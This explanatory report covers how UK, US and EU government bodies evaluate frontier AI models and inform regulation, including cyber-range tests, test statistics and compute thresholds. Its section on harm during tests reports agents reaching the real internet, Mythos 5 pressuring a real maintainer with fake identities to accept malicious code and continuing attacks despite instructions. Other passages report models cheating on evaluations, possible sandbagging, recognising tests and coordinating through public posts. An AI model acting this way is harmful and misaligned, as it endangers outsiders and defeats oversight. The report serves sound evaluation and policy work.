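# How government AI evaluation bodies inform regulation and keep technical expertise in the state

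## What government AI evaluators are and how they differ from regulators

Government AI evaluators are publicly funded teams that test advanced AI models and report what they find to ministers and officials. The oldest dates from 2023. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the technical staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most versatile AI models under EU law. The US centre sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Only the European team belongs to an authority with legal power over AI developers, so what governments can do with the test results differs greatly.

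Governments set these teams up because companies know far more about their models than the officials who must write or apply rules. A company has the model, its training records and test results, and the people who built it, while an official by default has the company's published account and few colleagues who can tell whether it is right. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, urged developers to listen when their scientists "warn of serious dangers", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). His appeal implies that such warnings start inside the companies, where ministers may never hear them.

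A government can narrow the gap by testing models itself, ideally before release. The AI Security Institute says it has pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the developers it tests.

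An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, it might test whether a model can write working attack code, whether it switches off a monitoring tool that gets in its way, or whether a determined user can trick it into giving weapons instructions. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. A technical evaluation body is a publicly funded team that tests AI models or assesses their risks and reports to government, with or without legal powers of its own. A regulator is a public authority that can impose legally binding duties, orders or penalties. An organisation can be both a technical evaluation body and a regulator, as the AI Office is.

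### Measuring, judging, making rules, enforcing them

In a hypothetical case, a government team gets early access to a new model three weeks before its release and tests whether it can break into a mock company network without human help. In seven runs out of ten, the model breaks in and reaches the payroll server, which the developer's previous model never did.

The team's measurement does not yet show that the release would be a mistake. A result of seven out of ten on an undefended mock network may mean little for a large bank with security staff on shift all night, but a lot for a small hospital.

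Judging whether the risk is acceptable requires facts from outside the test, such as how many real networks resemble the mock one, whether defenders could use the same model to find their own weak points first, and whether a free model will do the same thing in four months. It also requires deciding how much danger some people should bear so that others can have a useful product, which more test runs can't settle.

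If ministers decide the risk is too high, they still need a rule that covers other developers as well as this one. For example, the rule might restrict any model above a certain score on a certain test to vetted customers. Somebody then has to enforce it by checking what the company did, ordering it to stop if it broke the rule, and perhaps fining it.

Public argument about AI safety often confuses these four jobs. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie disputes the claim that UK AISI already gives Britain all the protection it needs. Ritchie says the institute exists to understand dangerous capabilities and advise government on them. If it found a serious risk, it could suggest a fix to the developer, but the developer could refuse.

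In the invented case, UK AISI would tell the company and ministers but have no power to do more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise states that "AISI is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The MPs want Government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

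They also list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, spread across all four jobs. Britain has no statutory power to get access to models, which limits measuring. It has no definition of acceptable harm, so there is no standard for judging. It also has no general law on frontier AI and no power to halt a deployment. The missing definition may be the most awkward gap, because a power to stop a release is of limited use without agreement on how much risk is too much.

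The outcome would be similar if the case arose in Washington. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. The centre could share its seven-out-of-ten result with the company and with other agencies, and the result might in time shape a standard that companies could choose whether to follow.

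In the EU, the European Commission can both evaluate AI models and enforce the law, so an evaluation finding could lead to an order. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the Commission's powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, include evaluating general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can also request information and measures from the models' providers and apply sanctions. The EU's legislators, not the AI Office, wrote the Act.

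The jobs of evaluators and regulators are less clearly separated in practice. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham then set out four principles of his own, including human control at every level and independent checks on developers.

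The institute advised and the politician decided, as the division of labour requires. But that sentence goes well beyond a test score because it contains a forecast and a warning, and a prime minister who has received a warning in writing and means to publish it will find it harder to do nothing. The institute is also due to propose standards, which is much closer to making rules than running tests is. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

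### Names and mandates from Bletchley to 2026

The British body began in 2023 as a government taskforce, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a Lords committee complained of "continual name changes" and found the choice of the earlier names curious.

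The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out a wide remit, citing concerns about misuse, international security, disrupted labour markets and unaccountable power in the hands of a few. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put the emphasis on crime, cyber-attacks and weapons. The remit narrowed less than the new name suggests. The institute still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of models that do not, and how AI systems might influence people's views.

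The institute's legal position has hardly changed, although the government elected in 2024 promised to put it on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it. The government also promised to consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister's answer began with the policy that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that policy, a medicines regulator might oversee AI in medical devices, for example, but no particular regulator would be responsible for the underlying model. By April 2026 the institute's official role was to "build an evidence base" for government decisions,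 according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Seven months later the Commons committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI.

On 22 July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The AI minister appears to have been there by September too, judging by the letterhead of Narayan (2026), a letter to the Commons committee. UK AISI's move brought the evaluators closer to the centre of power. It also put the people who look for AI's dangers in the department responsible for promoting the technology, through AI strategy and efforts to get civil servants using it.

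The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. Lutnick had explained a few days earlier that companies would want somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

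CAISI's latest name, CAISSI, is part of a wider change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI. The Vice President used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. CAISSI's mission statement opens with the same sentence as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the name seems to have changed more than the purpose.

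The 2025 change was more substantial. NIST directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a diplomatic task that is unusual for a testing laboratory. Washington may have in mind rules like those the AI Office enforces. Two public teams could therefore run the same test on the same model, one to help apply a law and the other for a government that would prefer the law not to apply to American firms.

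The European Commission created the EU's AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The AI Act entered into force that August, so the office had a law to prepare for from the start. It develops methods for evaluating general-purpose models, helps decide which of them pose systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models), and investigates possible breaches. Only part of the office does this work. Of the six units that the Commission lists, one handles AI safety and another regulation and compliance, while others promote AI research, innovation and uptake, so the EU, like the UK, has not separated promotion from scrutiny.

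### Where each body stands in law

Similar organisations have spread to ten countries besides Britain, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and Britain helped set up many of them. The table rows from Japan down give each body's home and parent at launch.

| Body | Where it sits | Legal basis | Power over developers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, since the July 2026 reorganisation | Government decision | None; access is voluntary | Cabinet Office ministers |
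| US CAISSI | NIST | Commerce Secretary's decision, 2025 | None; agreements are voluntary | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024, and the AI Act | Evaluations, information requests, corrective measures, fines | European Commission |
| Japan AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | None | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, with other ministries |
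| South Korea AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Government decision; since January 2026 also the AI Basic Act | None of its own; the ministry holds them | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute (May 2024) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | None | Works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority |
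| Canadian AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | None | The same department |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute (January 2025) | A network of universities and research partners under the IndiaAI Mission | Government decision | None | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Australian AI Safety Institute (announced November 2025) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | None | The same department |

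(The Canadian institute also goes by CAISI, the abbreviation its American counterpart used until 2026. The two are unrelated.)

Two of these bodies have a basis in statute, but their powers differ. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. The Act gives the power to investigate companies and order corrections to the minister, so the institute itself cannot compel anyone. The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission. The powers legally belong to the Commission, and the office's staff exercise them on its behalf.

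The rest exist because a government decided to create them. A prime minister moved UK AISI between departments as part of a Whitehall reorganisation, and a cabinet secretary renamed the American centre and changed its purpose by announcement. Neither change needed a vote in the legislature, and closing either body would probably not need one.

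## How a government team tests an AI model

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, which used a mock company network named Zero Energy. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, broke into the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got in. The test is a good example to follow from start to finish because the institute published its design, costs and weaknesses along with the scores.

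### Access and the choice of threat

A team first needs the model. EU law can compel a developer to hand it over, but in Britain and the United States the developer has to agree. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The government team and the company have to agree on which version of the model the team gets, for how long, and with which safeguards running. UK AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off between 10 and 13 November, about a week before the model launched. Government status probably helps a team get this kind of access, because a company has good reason not to give a stranger a model that will attack networks on request. UK AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that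 can disable these safeguards.

Even when a company grants access, the testing window may be too short, or the company may keep training the model after the test. UK AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a mock network, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, so even an accurate report on that version would have been out of date.

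The team also has to choose a threat, meaning a particular harm that a particular kind of attacker might cause with the model's help. For Zero Energy, the threat was a model that breaks into a well-defended company by itself. This is close to the danger OpenAI describes in its safety rules. Under those rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

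Classified knowledge is most useful at this stage. UK AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, when designing its harder networks. Intelligence staff see attacks that victims never make public, and they can steer evaluators towards the ones that matter without explaining how they know. But a team can only test for threats that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, a model under test at UK AISI set about deceiving real people, which nobody had planned to measure.

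### Building the task

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can practise attacks. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. Its builders planted a route through the network for the model to find. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. Once several models can finish a range, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which is the most dangerous.

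UK AISI therefore built harder cyber ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for the most powerful administrator accounts. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. The evaluators tell it only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

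They also planted no route in Zero Energy. This makes a success more impressive, because the model had to find a weakness the builders did not know about, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. The model might have been incompetent, or the network might have had no way in. On a range with a planted route, the builders know that a solution exists and can count how many steps a model completed.

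### Elicitation

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability in a test. It matters because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. If the evaluators give the model poor tools or stop it too early, the score comes out low and gives false reassurance.

Evaluators usually cap how much computing a model may use on a task, and the cap alone makes a large difference to the results. UK AISI found that raising it changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the whole field seemed to be advancing. The right cap depends on the attacker, since a foreign intelligence service would spend far more on one break-in than a petty criminal would. A government is better placed than most testers to guess how much an attacker would spend.

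Zero Energy's results may understate the two Astra models' abilities. UK AISI noted that a larger budget, better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The institute did not measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a different kind of study, which has its own published guidance. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tested ten detection methods on models.

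### The Zero Energy results

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, but it solved the range in all 11 runs it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

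Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the people who built the test had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools when they needed to. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Much of the technical report consists of caveats, which Zorz sets out. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone trying to stop it. The builders had turned off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well inside the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, whereas most organisations rely on the cloud and have years of untidy old systems. In a real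 organisation, defenders would make an attack harder, but neglected old systems would probably make it easier.

A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started from a better position than the designers intended. The comparison between models probably still holds, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The claim that the models beat a hardened network is somewhat weaker, because one layer of the hardening did not work. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, but UK AISI had not set out to measure how models perform against a misconfigured network.

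UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own view that both models have reached the "Critical" level. Irregular, a private testing company, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if the teams mean different things by "hardened". An official who has to act on them should ask each team which protections were running.

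### A Chinese model on an easier range

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download the trained model. In July 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used "The Last Ones" and gave the model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) for each attempt.

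NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June, reached step 11. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a foothold in the network. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Overall, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

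The average step reached is more informative about Kimi K3 than its single success, and testers can measure it only on a range with a planted route. Even so, the score does not show which ability a weaker model lacks. The Decoder pointed out in its report on UK AISI's tests of open-weight models that a weaker model may not know enough about hacking, or may lose track of its plan over a long attack. Those tests may also have slightly underestimated the models, because UK AISI had not tuned its setup for them.

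For an official, the main difference between open-weight and closed models is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. Tests of closed models can give officials advance notice of what open-weight models may later be able to do. UK AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. But UK AISI has warned that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

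### What ten failures prove

Models behave somewhat differently each time, so a model that fails to break into a test network in all ten runs might still succeed in others. Ten failures are therefore not enough for a report to state that the model "could not" break in.

Let *p* be the model's true chance of success in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest value of *p* that the result leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

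*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The model could therefore succeed in about one run out of four and still have failed all ten by chance. The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. But an official can't tell from ten runs whether the rate is zero or close to 26%, and an attacker can try more than once.

| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per run (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
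|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A government can afford that for an important decision, but perhaps not for every model and every threat. The runs also have to fit into the days the developer allows.

The Zero Energy successes look reliable by the same arithmetic. With the same 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts has a true success rate of at least 78%, and one that succeeds in 11 out of 11 has a rate of at least 76%. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts is much less informative, since the usual 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

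Rankings also need care, because chance can produce a gap between two models' scores. On "The Last Ones", the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored higher on a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%, but the difference was within the margin of error.

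The formula accounts only for bad luck. If all ten runs used the same faulty tool or the same low budget, the model could fail every time in the test and still succeed easily elsewhere, and more runs would only repeat the mistake. The claim that a model "could not do it" is therefore nearly always too strong. An official should read it as "it did not do it in ten tries on this network, with these tools and this budget", and ask what a better-equipped attacker could change.

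### Cheating and broken tasks

A score can also be wrong because the model reached the goal in a way the test should not have allowed. For example, a model might find a leaked answer instead of doing the hacking, and the automatic scorer would count that as a success. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did, can be too long for a person to check in full. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. UK AISI has published software, including Inspect Scout and Transect, that helps evaluators search transcripts and decide which parts to examine closely. Evaluators can still miss problems in the parts that the search doesn't find.

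Low scores also need checking. In some of UK AISI's July 2026 runs, the model treated the task as unsolvable within the intended limits because of a mistake in the written instructions. The institute now also checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, in a sealed environment on its research platform as an experiment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. This may not matter much for a test of hacking skill, but it matters a great deal for a test of whether a model behaves well, because good behaviour under observation may not carry over to ordinary use.

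A public team has the advantage of being able to test several companies' models on the same task. UK AISI's July tests covered seven models. If every model fails at the same point, the task itself may be at fault.

### Reporting the results

The developer usually needs to see the findings, both to fix problems and to correct errors. Transcripts can contain sensitive material, so the two sides have to agree who may read them. When UK AISI and Anthropic investigated one set of transcripts together, a few researchers at each organisation saw the full text and a larger group saw a redacted version, according to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. UK AISI also shared them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. (Embedded evaluators, whom a company gives employee-like access over an extended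 period, work under terms of their own.)

Unlike the developer's engineers, officials need to know which defences the model overcame and what to do about it. A government team can pass its results directly to an agency that advises the people at risk, as happened with Zero Energy. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

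A government can also check whether laboratory results hold in its own systems. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the former science department, tried out frontier models for defending public-sector networks.

Caveats can easily get lost between the technical report and the minister's summary. A summary of Zero Energy could accurately state that the model took over a hardened network in every run. A good briefing would also need to explain that the network was small and had no defenders, that one protection was switched off, and that there was a mistake in the setup.

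### When the test itself does harm

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, over the previous three days, agents under test had gone onto the real internet and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

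The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs it counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so no model broke out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Both choices were common practice and made sense for measuring the models' full ability. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

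One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and materials it had left behind. This is a security problem, and it also undermines the statistics. The formula for ten failures assumes that each run is independent, which is not true if one run can help the next.

UK AISI (2026) then investigated why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when it said, in answer to a separate question, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It often justified itself by claiming, on poor evidence,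 that the maintainer was simulated. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 believed, or at least wrote, the same thing about a real person. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In a separate set of simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks 29.2% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

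Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests built by one of the company's partners. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

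Such an accident is arguably worse for a public body, which may end up attacking the citizens it exists to protect. UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must justify each exception. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. These controls can make the tests less accurate, because an agent that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may score lower than it should. UK AISI is trying to reduce this effect by restricting which parts of the internet an agent can reach instead of cutting it off altogether.

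## How technical work shapes rules before they apply

Officials learn about one model from a test, but a law has to define in advance which models it covers, including ones nobody has built yet. Technical staff shape that choice by advising on legal thresholds. They also write the guidance that companies follow before any case arises and contribute to the scientific reviews that politicians cite when they legislate.

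### Why laws count operations

Ideally, a law about dangerous AI models would apply only to dangerous models, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and even then the test results depend on how well the testers draw those abilities out. A developer planning a training run in January needs to know then whether extra duties will apply in June.

Legislators in Brussels and California therefore chose a stand-in, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this figure roughly in advance because they have to buy or rent the chips. Officials can check it against records of how many chips ran and for how long. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford that much compute.

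Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic that AI chips do. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The same number had appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

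In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class, and its developer can argue that it is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that class, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of sixty independent experts. California defines a "frontier model" by the compute threshold alone, regardless of what the model can do.

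### A worked example

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token it processes in training, the model uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

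6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold, so EU law would presume that it poses systemic risk. It reaches only 18% of California's threshold, so it would not count as a frontier model there. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 83 trillion tokens to cross the Californian threshold.

An official could check the developer's figure against the hardware used. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 52 days to do the work. If a developer ran that many chips for four months but claimed a much smaller total, the official would have reason to question the claim.

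The rule is less reliable for many current designs. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count towards its compute total. If the invented model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its compute would drop to 1.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. But reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total, because SB 53 names it and the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training.

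### Capable models below the line

The rule of six comes from research on how language models improve with scale. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, was first author of one of the best-known papers in that field, published in 2020. In December 2026 he published figures that make compute look like a much weaker guide than legislators had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. It adds that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so an official who relied on those estimates might have wrongly placed some of the models above the threshold.

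*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. Citing a clarification on social media, the forum user backslashN reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total already includes reinforcement learning, so adding it would not push the models over 10^26. Another user in the same discussion pointed out that the statement covers "most" models and that Anthropic's largest may well exceed 10^26. If so, the company would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties specific to a frontier model would not apply to its smaller models, however capable they are.

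California's line therefore seems to miss some of the models its legislature had in mind. The EU has nearly the opposite problem, because its line may soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The AI Office would have to spread its staff over many models, some of them well behind the best. Raising the EU line to 10^26 would shorten the list, but the presumption would miss most of the 2026 Claude models, and the Commission would have to designate the capable ones individually.

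A single compute threshold can't solve this, because progress creates reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, so legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models with that ability. But the biggest training runs also keep growing, and if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise. The AI Act leans towards the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, even though the arrival of a better model doesn't make existing ones safer.

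Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use a different measure, pretraining loss. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposed the limits as a way for companies to pace themselves, but a legislator who wants to replace compute might be tempted to use loss because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs.

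The evidence so far suggests that a legal limit on pretraining loss would also have faults. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can account for such differences, and Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on it. A limit on loss could therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks.

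Loss can also fall much faster than capability improves. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. Measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. The loss figures come from text in OpenAI's own codebase, while Anthropic uses different text, so nobody can rank the two companies' models this way. A government team could make such comparisons possible by measuring every developer's models on the same secret collection of text.

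Anthropic suggests combining measures of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model. These measures are closer to what legislators care about, but they lack most of compute's advantages because developers can't know the results before training and officials can't get them from chip logs. Compute is probably still useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, provided that somebody then tests those near the threshold.

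### Who can move the lines

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes, by Commission decision | No |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The state legislature |
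| Who advises | AI Office staff and the Scientific Panel | The state's Department of Technology |

The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi reported. The official text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

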